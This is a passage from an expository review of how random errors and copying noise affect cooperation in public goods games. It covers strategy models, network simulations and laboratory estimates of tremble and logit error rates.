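Pinheiro and colleagues used a very favourable m of 0.85 in most of their tests. In the previous section, one round of punishment was slightly too weak at m = 0.4, since four players need an m of at least 0.41 when δ = 0.9 and nobody slips.

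Cooperation also falls as groups grow, because a single mistake interrupts everyone's contributions. If all members use the rule and each choice has a 5 percent chance of flipping, a pair cooperates in 86 percent of choices over a long game, a group of four in 78 percent and a group of ten in 59 percent. Conformity doesn't fall, with F at about 0.9 in all three cases, because members always intend the same thing.

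In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) designed a strategy that repairs errors without letting anyone profit from them. A player who uses it, called a friendly rival, aims at full cooperation but never lets another player earn more than they do in the long run. If everyone plays this way, nobody gains by switching strategies. A player who switches can't earn more than the others, so can't earn more than the group average, which is highest when everyone gives.

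The strategy has five rules:

- Give if everyone gave in the last round.
- After a breakdown, give if you have failed at least as often as everyone else since the last round of full cooperation. This means accepting punishment for your own mistake.
- Give nothing if someone else has failed more often than you.
- If the last full cooperation is too long ago to remember, give when all but one player gave in the last round.
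- In all other cases, give nothing.

An extra condition stops a player from giving when the numbers of failures differ too much. The table shows what happens in a group of three if Alice makes one mistake. Each player has 20 tokens and the fund doubles, so m is 2/3.

| Round | Alice gives | Bob gives | Charlie gives | Alice earns | Bob and Charlie each earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
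| 1 | 0 (a slip) | 20 | 20 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

In round 2 Alice has failed once and the others haven't, so Alice gives and the others don't. After that round, everyone has failed once, and all three give again in round 3. Each player, including Alice, earned 60 tokens over the first two rounds instead of 80, so Alice would have gained nothing by slipping deliberately.

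If another error occurs just as the group is about to recover, the players need two more rounds and a longer memory. To correct every combination of up to N − 1 errors, they must remember the last 2N − 1 rounds (five for three players, seven for four). They must also know who failed, whereas T_k and All-or-None players need only the total. Murase and Baek point out that a player needs only the last round and the differences between members' failure counts, not the exact order of past moves.

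At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, groups of two, three and four friendly rivals cooperated 99.9, 99.7 and 97.8 percent of the time. In evolutionary simulations of the three-player game, friendly rivals dominated at all the moderate benefits and population sizes tested. None of 5 million randomly drawn challengers with the same memory length had a better chance of taking over than a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage. Murase and Baek have not proved that every possible challenger would fail this test in groups of three or more.

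The high percentages are averages over an endless game. If three mistakes in quick succession push a group of three into mutual defection, the group returns to cooperation only when two members give by mistake in the same round. At that error rate, this happens about once in 33 million rounds. More frequent errors would shorten the wait but also cause more breakdowns, and Murase and Baek suspect that any fixed error rate limits the size of the group that can cooperate this way.

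A simpler way to forgive mistakes is to check the partner's moves less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models pairs in which checking lowers a player's payoff. Some players start with tit-for-tat and, once the partner has proved cooperative, check only a quarter of the time, so they miss many mistakes. Adding these players, along with others who tried to exploit them, raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most when the error rate was around 2 to 3 percent.

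### Models in which errors do more harm

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found a much less hopeful result for pairs of neighbours on a network. They calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for the population to cooperate more than half the time. On a network where this ratio must exceed 7 in a one-shot game, endless repetition without errors lowers the threshold to 3 if players react only to their partner's last move and without randomness. Any error raises the threshold back to 7.

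The jump is abrupt because the game never ends, so even the rarest error eventually happens, and from then on tit-for-tat pairs cooperate only half the time. In a ten-round game, an error rate of one in a million would make almost no difference. Players who also remember their own last move need a ratio of only 1.8 on the same network when there are no errors, and they keep some advantage when errors are rare. At higher error rates, repetition hinders cooperation for them too.

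Sun and colleagues' findings don't refute Choi and Huhh's result on stability, which is about whether a population that already cooperates can keep out newcomers. Errors can help it do so and still reduce the average level of cooperation that Sun and colleagues measure. They track that average as strategies replace one another over a very long time, when differences in payoff only slightly affect who copies whom. They also study only pairs. Their simple players would probably do worse in a group, where one mistake can provoke several people at once.

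*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Nath and Al-amin, 2026) simulated 100 players who met in pairs for 20 rounds at a time. Players had ten possible strategies, and each move was reversed with probability ε. The table gives the average share of cooperative moves over eight runs at each error rate. The last column corrects for the reversed moves, because if players intend to cooperate in a share x of moves, the observed share is (1 − 2ε)x + ε.

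| Error rate | Observed cooperation | Spread across runs (points) | Intended cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 83.9% | 2.7 | 83.9% |
| 2% | 82.2% | 2.9 | 83.5% |
| 5% | 79.3% | 2.3 | 82.5% |
| 10% | 73.9% | 8.8 | 79.9% |
| 15% | 72.9% | 16.3 | 82.8% |
| 20% | 55.0% | 29.4 | 58.4% |

Most of the decline in cooperation at error rates up to 15 percent therefore came from the errors themselves, since players intended to cooperate about as often as before. At 20 percent, however, about half the runs stayed cooperative and the other half fell into mutual defection.

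Li and colleagues report a sharp transition near 15 percent, but eight runs are too few to establish it. They label the spread a standard error, but eight values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error of 0.29, so it is presumably the standard deviation. In that case, the average at 20 percent is uncertain by about ten points either way. The result still suggests that a population can withstand fairly frequent errors and then fail in some runs but not in others.

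The thresholds shouldn't carry over to groups. Many of the surviving players in this simulation used a rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row. At ε = 5 percent, a partner who means to cooperate defects by mistake twice in a row with a probability of 0.25 percent. In a four-player public goods game where members see only the total, the chance that at least one of the other three makes a mistake in each of two successive rounds is 2 percent, eight times as high. Waiting for two defections in a row is therefore much less effective at preventing retaliation against mistakes in a group than in a pair, and a larger group needs players who tolerate some failures to contribute in every round.

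*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* models a different game, in which groups must collect enough contributions to avoid a probable loss. Some members always give a fixed amount, and others adjust to what the group has given. When the risk was high, mistakes in carrying out an intended contribution helped selfish strategies spread and made groups less likely to reach the target.

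## Simulations of groups that plan, imitate or conform

Evolutionary models show which rules survive over many generations. Other simulations fix the players' rule in advance and follow a single group through a game of ordinary length. Their results differ on whether random errors help or harm cooperation, mostly because the simulated players respond to one another in different ways.

### Three ways to match the others

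Suppose four players all mean to give 20 tokens in the first round, and each choice has a 5 percent chance of being a uniform tremble. From the second round on, everyone follows the same rule, which is to give either the group's average from the previous round, the lowest contribution they saw in that round, or 90 percent of the average. The table gives the expected contribution per player under each rule.

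| Rule | Round 10, no trembles | Round 10, ε = 5% | Long run, no trembles | Long run, ε = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the average | 20 | 16.0 | 20 | 10 |
| Match the lowest | 20 | 9.1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Give 90% of the average | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

Players who match the group average respond equally to high and low errors. Each round, the average contribution moves 5 percent of the way toward 10 tokens, the mean of a uniformly random error. If every error were a contribution of zero, the average would fall to 12 tokens by round 10 and eventually to zero.

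Players who match the lowest contribution all follow an accidental decrease but ignore an accidental increase. Their contributions can recover only if all four players make an error in the same round, which happens about once in 160,000 rounds. The half token they still contribute in the long run comes entirely from errors.

Under the 90 percent rule, contributions fall whether or not anyone makes mistakes. Mistakes lower contributions slightly in the first eleven rounds and raise them from the twelfth, because by then the average mistaken contribution is larger than the intended one.

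Conformity looks the same in all three groups. F is about 0.9 in every round, as it was among All-or-None players. In Pereda's Bayesian model, players instead respond to the whole spread of contributions.

### People match imperfectly

The 90 percent rule is closest to what people do, though it is too generous. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play the four-person game with 20 tokens and m = 0.4. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

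On average, the students wanted to give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token the others gave. If the others gave 20, the average student would give about 9.5. Of the students, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Another 12 percent gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and the remaining 10 percent fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every time, and reported what they expected the others to give. They gave more than their tables predicted. Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates imply that a student gave about 0.77 tokens more for each extra token expected from the others. That is less than full matching, so contributions fell. Arechar and colleagues' coefficient near one is consistent with this, because players can match every change in last round's contributions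 and still give a little less than that round's level.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the experiment. When they replaced the students with perfect matchers, contributions stayed at the starting level of 8 tokens. When the simulated players used the students' own tables and way of forming expectations, contributions fell almost exactly as in the laboratory. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds, so contributions decline even without free riders if group members match imperfectly.

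These simulations contain no trembles, but their estimates help predict the effect of trembles. Four players who used the average table and expected others to repeat their last contributions would settle at contributions of 1.7 tokens each, or 2.4 with 5 percent uniform trembles.

The students also changed their expectations slowly. In forming a new expectation, they put a weight of about 0.42 on what the others had just given and about 0.57 on their old expectation, which reduces the effect of a slip. In an earlier example, four perfect matchers gave 20 tokens each until one slipped to zero, and they ended at 15 each. They would end at 17.9 if they updated their expectations as the Zurich students did. With 5 percent trembles, perfect matchers who updated this slowly would be giving 17.8 tokens in round 10, compared with 16.0 in the table.

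The estimates explain only about a third of the variation in individual contributions. Some of the rest may be random error, and some probably comes from lasting differences between people.

### Players who think they can influence others

Reshuffling the groups removed most of the reason to give strategically. In a fixed group, a player might give more in the hope that others will follow. *Bounded learning and planning in public goods games* (Godara and Herminghaus, 2023) simulates players who reason this way but have limited planning ability and memory.

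Each player expects the others to raise their average contribution by ξ+ for each token the player gives above that average, and to lower it by ξ− for each token the player gives below it. Players begin with ξ+ = 0.1 and ξ− = 0.5, so they expect giving less than the average to have a larger effect than giving more.

These starting beliefs already give a selfish player a reason to contribute. At m = 0.4, a player who gives one token less than the others saves 0.6 tokens now. The player expects each of the other three to give half a token less in the next round, which costs 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6 tokens. The loss continues in later rounds because the player expects the others to raise their contributions again only slowly. Giving one token more than the others costs 0.6 tokens and brings back only 0.12 in the next round. A player with these beliefs therefore has a reason to match the others' contributions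 but little reason to exceed them.

The computational bound K limits how well players can plan by restricting how far their planned distribution of contributions can depart from a habitual one, which is centred on 10 tokens. At K = 0 a player acts purely from habit, and with unlimited K the player carries out the best plan. A player whose habit was to choose all 21 amounts equally often would need a K of about 3 to give zero every time. Players always draw their contributions from a probability distribution, so their choices are random in much the same way as in logit choice.

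After each round, players revise ξ+ and ξ− to fit what they have seen. A memory setting determines how much weight players give to older rounds, and those with the lowest setting never revise their beliefs.

In groups of four identical players who played 100 rounds, learning generally lowered contributions, and did so faster when K was higher. Godara and Herminghaus show why a player who believes it has no influence should give nothing. Good planners who learn from experience tend to move toward giving nothing.

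They found an exception at K ≈ 3, where a medium-length memory raised contributions again. There, players' beliefs changed more from round to round and were more often in the region where both ξ+ and ξ− are positive. This suggested that noise in contributions might raise cooperation by keeping beliefs changing.

To test this idea, Godara and Herminghaus put one noisy member in a group with three players whose K and memory they chose at random. The noisy member had K = 0 and gave 10 tokens on average, whatever the others did. As the variance of this member's contributions increased, the group's average contribution rose. The noisy member's average stayed the same, so the increase must have come from the other three.

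The larger swings made the other players revise their beliefs in bigger steps, and they spent more time believing that they had a positive influence on the group. They were wrong about at least the noisy player, who ignored everyone else, and were apparently mistaking coincidences for responses.

This simulation is the closest to a laboratory group, with four fixed members, 20 tokens and payoffs structured like those of the usual game. But it lasts 100 rounds instead of ten, and only one member has added noise. If every member made random errors drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 tokens, the errors would also pull high contributions toward 10. The simulation removes this effect by holding the noisy member's average contribution constant.

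Real people might also respond differently. Someone who sees a group member give 20, then 0, then 15 could conclude that cooperation with that person is pointless. Godara and Herminghaus say that nobody has yet tested their prediction in people.

The benefit might also shrink as groups grow, since the simulated players learned that they had less influence in larger groups. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* describes a related strategic advantage from learning erratically. It argues that this advantage should be greatest between two players, because one player's erratic behaviour then has the most effect on the other, but the same patterns also appeared in public goods games with three players.

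### Noise in copying successful players

Most physicists' simulations of public goods games use simpler players who always contribute or never do, and who sometimes copy someone else. A player x picks another player y and copies y's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp((payoff of x − payoff of y) / κ)).

The parameter κ sets the copying noise. (Many papers call it K, but it is unrelated to Godara and Herminghaus's computational bound.) *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) describes the two extremes. As κ approaches zero, x copies y only if y earned more. As κ grows without limit, payoffs no longer affect whether x copies y.

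A copying error lasts until the player next copies someone, whereas a tremble lasts one round. Unlike a tremble, a copying error cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, because nobody is left to copy it from. The population therefore stays as it is once everyone contributes or nobody does.

Suppose that contributing costs 1 unit in a group of four, and all four players contribute until one lapses into never contributing. The players then revise their strategies one at a time, each comparing payoffs with a random other member. Everyone receives the same share of the fund, so a free rider always earns 1 unit more than a contributor. The fourth column of the table gives the calculated chance that the group returns to full contribution if nobody lapses again. The last column gives the share of time the group would spend contributing fully if lapses and accidental switches to contributing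 were rare and equally common.

| κ | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 more | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less | Recovery after one lapse | Share of time at full contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 36% | 5% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 71% | 43% |

Random errors in copying therefore help a small group recover, because some players fail to imitate the successful free rider. But they help only by making payoffs matter less. Even if players copied entirely at random, the group would contribute fully no more than half the time.

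Cooperation is more likely when players are spread over a network, because contributors can form clusters and earn more than free riders elsewhere. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, placed 10,000 players on a square grid, each in a group of five with four neighbours. They varied κ, the multiplier r and whether players revised their strategies all at once or one at a time.

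At r = 4.8, a moderate amount of copying noise raised the share of contributors, but more noise lowered it again. At r = 5.1 and above, the share fell steadily as noise increased if all players revised at once, but fell and then recovered if they revised one at a time.

In a group of five, a multiplier r above 5 makes m greater than 1, so there is no dilemma. Noise was harmful from the start only in these cases, where it led players to ignore an incentive to give.

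Guan and colleagues also ran versions in which some players were less likely to be copied. At r = 4.26, copying noise steadily raised the share of contributors when players revised one at a time, but when all players revised together, it did so only up to a certain noise level. So at least a little copying noise always helped cooperation in the dilemma cases that Guan and colleagues describe.

*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) simulated players on a square grid who interacted either in pairs or in groups of five. In pairs, contributors survived at the lowest r (relative to group size) when the noise level κ was moderate. In groups of five, they survived at the lowest r when κ was close to zero.

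Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to overlapping groups. Each player belonged to five groups at once, which connected players who were not neighbours. In Guan and colleagues' simulation, players collected a payoff only from the group around them, which probably explains why the two studies got different results for groups of the same size.

Javarone and Battiston (2018), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, simulated the game over a wide range of noise levels κ and multipliers r, again with 10,000 players in overlapping groups of five. At κ = 0.5, contributors survived when r was above 3.75 (m = 0.75). Around κ = 10, the network no longer helped them, and they took over only when r was above 5, as in a fully mixed population. At extremely high κ, either strategy could take over by chance, whatever the value of r.

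They also tried a mixed population in which some players copied with κ = 0.5 and the rest decided by coin flip. The network began to help contributors again when only about 3 percent of the players paid attention to payoffs.

None of these network benefits can occur in one fixed group of four, because contributors cannot cluster away from free riders when all four share a single fund. The only benefit of noise in copying there is the limited one shown in the table.

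Noise can also affect payoffs. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) models random payoff changes that apply to the whole population at once. An intermediate amount of this noise can let cooperators and defectors coexist in a prisoner's dilemma, where defectors would otherwise take over. But if players revise their strategies by comparing themselves with one other player, this noise does not change how the population evolves.

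Players may also misread how much others earned. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this error in a prisoner's dilemma in which an institution can pay cooperators and fine defectors. The error is a fixed percentage, so it is a bias rather than a random slip.

If cooperators and defectors misjudge each other's earnings by the same percentage, defection remains stable unless the incentive exceeds the cost of cooperating. In one example, cooperators underestimate defectors' earnings by 50 percent and defectors underestimate cooperators' by 10 percent. These errors make cooperation easier to maintain but harder to start. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, an incentive of about 0.65 is enough to protect a population that already cooperates, but establishing cooperation when everyone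 defects requires about 1.12.

### Random exploration

Players can also change strategy without copying anyone. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) simulated 100 players who met in random groups of five with r = 3, which gives m = 0.6. At each revision, a player usually copied someone who earned more, but with probability μ picked one of the available strategies at random.

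When the only strategies were contributing and not contributing, most players were defectors at every μ below 1. Contributors survived because exploration kept producing new ones, much as uniform trembles keep the average contribution above zero in a group of free riders.

Traulsen and colleagues argue that exploration rates above 10 percent are reasonable because about 20 percent of players contribute in laboratory games without punishment. In their model, though, exploration alone would sustain that many contributors only if players picked a strategy at random in about 35 percent of revisions. It seems more likely that many laboratory contributors give for other reasons.

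Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to take 1 from each defector in the group. Adding them changed the result, but defectors still won when exploration was rare. Contributors who don't punish could replace the punishers by drift, and defectors then took over.

With frequent exploration, contributors became the most common type. Random exploration kept introducing punishers, who reduced defectors' earnings, while ordinary contributors avoided the cost of punishing. At an exploration rate of μ = 0.18, the population could settle near either full contribution or full defection. At μ = 0.5, only the cooperative state remained.

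A similar effect is possible in a fixed group of four if its members can punish, since one punisher would be enough to make defection costly. But players in fixed groups also have reasons to retaliate or build a reputation, which this model leaves out. In the plain public goods game, players cannot punish, so exploration only provides a minimum level of contributions.

Players also might not keep exploring at a rate that benefits the group. *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2023) studies a two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 2. Populations that explored more were better off because their members cooperated by accident more often. Yet individuals who explored less earned more than their neighbours, and exploration rates evolved downward.

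### When an accident tips a crowd

Copying the majority, unlike copying the successful, doesn't favour free riders. Bruggeman and Sprik (2020), in *Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty*, consider protests, disasters and street fights, where people cannot work out what they will gain from cooperating. They assume that such people imitate those around them, and ask how cooperation can start when everyone starts by defecting.

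Their answer is accidental cooperation, which they attribute to "trembling hands". They adapt the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain how tiny magnets line up with their neighbours. Each person either cooperates, with a value of 1, or defects, with a value of −1/2. People are less dissatisfied when their neighbours behave as they do, and mutual cooperation reduces dissatisfaction more than mutual defection.

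The simulation repeatedly picks a person at random and calculates how a switch would change total dissatisfaction. The person switches if the total would fall or stay the same. If it would rise by d, the person switches with probability exp(−d/T), where T measures the turmoil of the situation. People can therefore switch against the majority, and they do so more often as turmoil rises.

At low turmoil, nobody cooperated for long. Above a critical level, enough people cooperated by accident to set off a cascade in which nearly everyone joined. At much higher levels, people switched at random between cooperating and not cooperating. The critical level was much lower in small networks than in large ones.

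The rule can be worked out exactly for four people who all see one another. One person cooperates by accident while the other three defect. With probability one quarter, the simulation picks that person next, and they go back to defecting. Otherwise it picks a defector, who is indifferent and joins in. With two cooperators, the next pick is equally likely to raise the number to three or lower it to one. After a third person joins, the fourth almost certainly follows if turmoil is low. One accident therefore leads the whole group to cooperate 60 percent of the time.

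Returning to defection is harder, because the first person to defect in a cooperating group raises dissatisfaction twice as much as the first to cooperate in a defecting group. This difference arises because Bruggeman and Sprik assign cooperation a value of 1 and defection a value of −1/2. If they had weighted both actions equally, an accident could tip a cooperating group into defection as easily as the reverse.

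The model matches a laboratory group of four only in size. Participants know the payoffs, can see what free riders earn and usually begin by giving about half their tokens. Bruggeman and Sprik themselves expect cooperation to end once people understand their situation and start to act strategically.

### Conformity combined with payoffs

Real players presumably care about both payoffs and what others do. *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli, 2018) mixed two kinds of players on a square grid with groups of five. Some copied neighbours according to payoffs, with κ = 0.5, and the others tended to adopt the most common strategy around them. Both rules involved chance.

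Without conformists, contributors and defectors coexisted at multipliers between about 3.75 and 5.5. Adding conformists narrowed that range, and the multiplier needed for everyone to contribute fell to about 4. But near the lower end of the range, conformists helped defectors. At a multiplier of 3.75, defectors took over when conformists made up between 20 and 70 percent of the population. When at least 97 percent were conformists, either contributors or defectors could win.

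Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, gave every player a mixture of the two motives instead. Their 1,000 players belonged to overlapping groups, with four neighbours each on average. In every round, each player picked a random neighbour and copied that neighbour's strategy with probability

α × (the neighbour's payoff advantage, scaled from 0 to 1) + (1 − α) × (the share of the player's neighbourhood using the neighbour's strategy).

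The weight α differed between players and stayed fixed throughout. The choice of neighbour and the decision whether to copy involved chance, but players made no errors in carrying out their strategies.

The effect of conformity depended on the shape of the network. On a ring where players were linked only to their nearest neighbors, it helped contributors. Without conformity, a few isolated defectors survived even at r = 4, because they earned more than all the contributors around them. Conformity eventually led these defectors to contribute like the majority. When most players were strongly conformist, contributors always took over at r = 3 or more.

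Manfredi and colleagues then rewired 5 percent of the links at random, which created shortcuts across the ring. Conformity now made almost no difference to average cooperation.

In a network where a few players had very many links, conformity mostly harmed cooperation. Without conformity, well-connected contributors earned a lot and their neighbours copied them, but with it these players began to copy their less successful neighbours. When conformity was strong, the population ended in full contribution about half the time once the multiplier r reached 3, and raising r further made little difference. But it also sometimes reached full contribution at r = 2 or less, which never happened without conformity.

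In a fixed group of four, everyone has the same neighbourhood, so the ring and the hubs are irrelevant and only the balance between payoffs and conformity matters. Suppose again that all four contribute, one lapses into free riding, and the players then revise one at a time by this rule. If they care only about payoffs, the others follow the free rider and contributions always end. The group returns to full contribution 45 percent of the time if they give both motives equal weight, and 88 percent of the time if they only conform. How well a small group recovers from a mistake would thus depend heavily on how strongly its members conform, which only experiments with people can measure.

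## Laboratory measurements of random choice

The theory and simulations so far assumed an error rate rather than measuring one. Pereda cites El-Gamal and Grether (1995), *Are People Bayesian?*, for the idea that people sometimes decide at random. In that experiment, students guessed where a sample of balls had come from, so its error rate describes mistakes in that task, not in a public goods game. Other researchers have since estimated errors in public goods games, where a mistake is harder to recognise because it can look like generosity.

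### Guessing the right cage

El-Gamal and Grether analysed the choices of 257 students at four colleges in California. Bingo cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenter picked a cage by lot, with a known chance of one third, one half or two thirds that it was A, and drew six balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. The students saw the six letters and said which cage they thought the balls came from. They made 14 to 21 such judgements and learned how well they had done only at the end. Some got a flat fee, while others got $10 if one judgement picked at random was right.

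The analysis assumes that each student had a cutoff for each of the three starting chances and chose cage A when the number of N's exceeded it. Three of the 512 possible sets of cutoffs turned out to matter. A student who correctly combines the sample and the starting chance, using Bayes's rule, has cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2. A student who ignores the starting chance uses 3 every time. A conservative student, who gives the starting chance too much weight, uses 5, 3 and 1.

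With probability ε a student trembles and picks either cage with equal chance. Half of these random picks agree with the rule by luck, so a student breaks the rule in only a share ε/2 of judgements. If x of a student's t judgements fit the rule, the probability of the whole record is

(1 − ε/2)^x × (ε/2)^(t − x).

El-Gamal and Grether searched for the set of rules that made all the records most probable, assigning each student to the rule that the student broke least often. The best estimate of ε is then twice the share of judgements that break the student's assigned rule. The table gives the estimates.

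| Students | One rule for all | Two rules | Three rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCLA | 30.8% | 26.1% | 23.9% |
| Pasadena City College | 40.9% | 27.7% | 25.6% |
| Occidental College | 40.5% | 33.4% | 29.9% |
| California State, Los Angeles | 48.4% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| All paid for accuracy | 31.2% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| All paid a flat fee | 45.7% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Everyone | 38.0% | 30.2% | 27.7% |

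El-Gamal and Grether penalised extra rules to avoid fitting a separate rule to each student's quirks, and this penalty favoured two rules for the whole sample. With two rules, they estimated that students chose at random about 30 percent of the time and broke their own rule about 15 percent of the time.

The estimated error rate falls as the number of rules rises, because some students who seemed to be making mistakes were consistently following another rule. The estimated tremble rate, ε, therefore depends on how well the researcher has guessed what people intended. Assigning each student the rule that best fits their choices also makes ε too low. When El-Gamal and Grether instead gave each student a probability of using each rule, the estimate for two rules rose only to 31.2 percent.

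The paper assumes that ε was the same for every student and every judgement. It is therefore good evidence that people depart from their usual rule, but it doesn't show that they do so equally often whether a mistake loses them a little or a lot.

### Close calls produce more errors

The paper includes the number of students who chose each cage in every situation, which is enough to check this assumption. The next table groups the 4,520 judgements by the chance that the better guess was right.

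| Chance that the better guess is right | Judgements | Share choosing the other cage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58–59% | 2,035 | 31% |
| 74% | 1,718 | 11% |
| 85% | 472 | 7% |
| 92–96% | 295 | 7% |

If everyone followed Bayes's rule and trembled 38 percent of the time, the last column would show 19 percent in every row. The three main rules disagree only on close calls, so part of the 31 percent comes from students who used a rule other than Bayes's. But all three rules give the same answer when the starting chance is one half, and in those judgements students still chose the worse cage in 19 percent of the close calls and 12 percent of the others.

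Costlier mistakes were rarer, as logit choice predicts, but they did not disappear. Even when the better guess was almost certainly right, 7 percent of judgements went the other way, the rate that a uniform tremble of about 15 percent would produce.

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) compares people with ChatGPT and reanalyses the choices of 221 of these students. In its model, a student forms a belief from the sample and the starting chance, possibly giving too much weight to either, and then makes a logit choice between the cages. This model and the single cutoff rule with uniform trembles both have four adjustable numbers, but the logit model fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −1773 against −1952 (closer to zero is better). Even a model in which everyone has correct beliefs and only the amount of logit noise is adjustable fitted better than the cutoff rule,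 with a log-likelihood of −1801.

That comparison uses the weakest version of the tremble model, in which everybody follows the same rule. Mu and colleagues also let students differ, and found three types. About half overweighted the sample. The rest had roughly correct beliefs but fell into two groups with very different amounts of noise. When the better guess has a 74 percent chance of being right, the noise estimates imply that the careful students (29 percent of the total) choose the other cage about 5 percent of the time and the careless ones (20 percent) about 35 percent of the time, so an average error rate describes neither group.

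Most of the errors only slightly lowered the students' chance of guessing right. Students paid for accuracy had 93.5 percent of the best possible chance, and students on a flat fee had 92.3 percent, which is not a significant difference. El-Gamal and Grether had found a clear gap in ε between the two groups. The two results are consistent if the flat-fee students made their extra errors mainly on close calls, though the reanalysis also lacked 26 paid students whose data file was corrupted.

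### Changing the price of giving

In the cage task, the researcher knows the right answer. In an ordinary public goods game, every player faces the same m in every round, so the researcher can't tell from the choices whether a player contributed by mistake or out of kindness.

Palfrey and Prisbrey got around this by varying the return from giving relative to keeping in their Caltech experiment, described in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*. Players were in groups of four. A token given to the fund earned every member V points, where V was 3, 6, 10 or 15. A token kept earned its owner r points, and the computer drew a new r between 1 and 20 for each player in each round. The MPCR is V/r, so it was sometimes above 1.

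A selfish player gives when r is below V and keeps when r is above it. Someone who enjoys giving has a higher cut-point and also gives when r is somewhat above V. Palfrey and Prisbrey tried every possible cut-point, chose the one that the fewest decisions violated, and counted those violations as errors.

The best single cut-point for all players was 1.1 times V, almost the selfish rule, and it misclassified 12.5 percent of decisions. Individual cut-points fitted 70 percent of the 256 ten-round records perfectly, and error rates in the rest were mostly low. Players who clearly stood to gain by giving kept their tokens in 4 percent of decisions. Palfrey and Prisbrey used this rate as a measure of background error because generosity can't explain it.

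The 4 percent figure may not hold in other experiments. Palfrey and Prisbrey compare it with an experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi in Japan, where giving also paid more than keeping but players contributed only 58 percent of their endowment. Those players were in groups of seven, worked on paper and had 20 seconds for each decision. Palfrey and Prisbrey had no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Some of the Japanese players may have wanted to do better than the others rather than to earn as much as possible.

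*Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996) reports a follow-up in Barcelona in which 48 students played with nine tokens each. The common cut-point that fit best was exactly the selfish one, and individual cut-points were spread about evenly on either side of it. But individuals were noisier than at Caltech. With a cut-point fitted to each player, about 60 percent of error rates were below 10 percent and another 25 percent were between 10 and 20 percent.

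### Errors at the edge

In the usual public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so a selfish player's errors can only raise contributions. An experimenter who assumes that every choice is deliberate will mistake the extra giving for kindness. Economists have called this the boundary effect.

Palfrey and Prisbrey could test in Barcelona whether a drop in mistakes can produce a decline in contributions, because their players sometimes had a selfish reason to give. The average contribution hardly changed, from 3.583 tokens out of nine in the first five rounds to 3.585 in the last five. But when Palfrey and Prisbrey dropped the cases in which giving benefited the player, they found contribution rates similar to those in ordinary experiments and a large decline from round to round. This decline appeared because players made fewer mistakes over time, and the remaining data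 included only mistakes of giving too much.

Errors should lower contributions when the best choice is to give everything, and neither raise nor lower them when the best choice lies in the middle. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, point to an experiment by Isaac and Walker in which each additional token in the fund was worth less than the one before, so the predicted total for selfish players lay between nothing and the full endowment. Groups gave more than this prediction when it was low, about the predicted amount when it was near half the endowment, and less when it was high, which altruism alone can't explain. *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory* reports something similar from another game with an equilibrium inside the range. Players made few mistakes, and with repetition the average, median and most common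 contributions all followed the equilibrium.

The boundary effect can't fully explain giving, however. In the Caltech sessions where the price of giving varied, players facing a price of 3.33 times the return gave about as rarely as the background error rate would suggest. Palfrey and Prisbrey then ran an extra session in which everyone faced that price in every round. Contributions started high and fell, as in the usual experiments. The students came from the same pool and used the same software, so there is no obvious reason for them to have made many more errors. Something about playing repeatedly at a fixed, common price made them give, but Palfrey and Prisbrey couldn't identify what it was.

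### How much giving can noise produce?

Anderson and colleagues worked out what logit choice implies for the standard game. They replace the λ of the earlier logit formula with its inverse, the noise level μ, which is measured in the same units as the payoff. A larger μ therefore means more random choices. The endowment and the others' gifts are the same whatever the player gives, so they cancel, leaving

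density of c proportional to exp(−(1 − m)c/μ).

In a logit equilibrium, players' choices are noisy, and their expectations about one another match how they actually behave. In the standard public goods game, these expectations do not affect players' choice probabilities.

The average gift depends on one number, a = (1 − m)e/μ, which is the cost of giving everything away divided by the noise level. The average share of the endowment given is

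1/a − 1/(exp(a) − 1).

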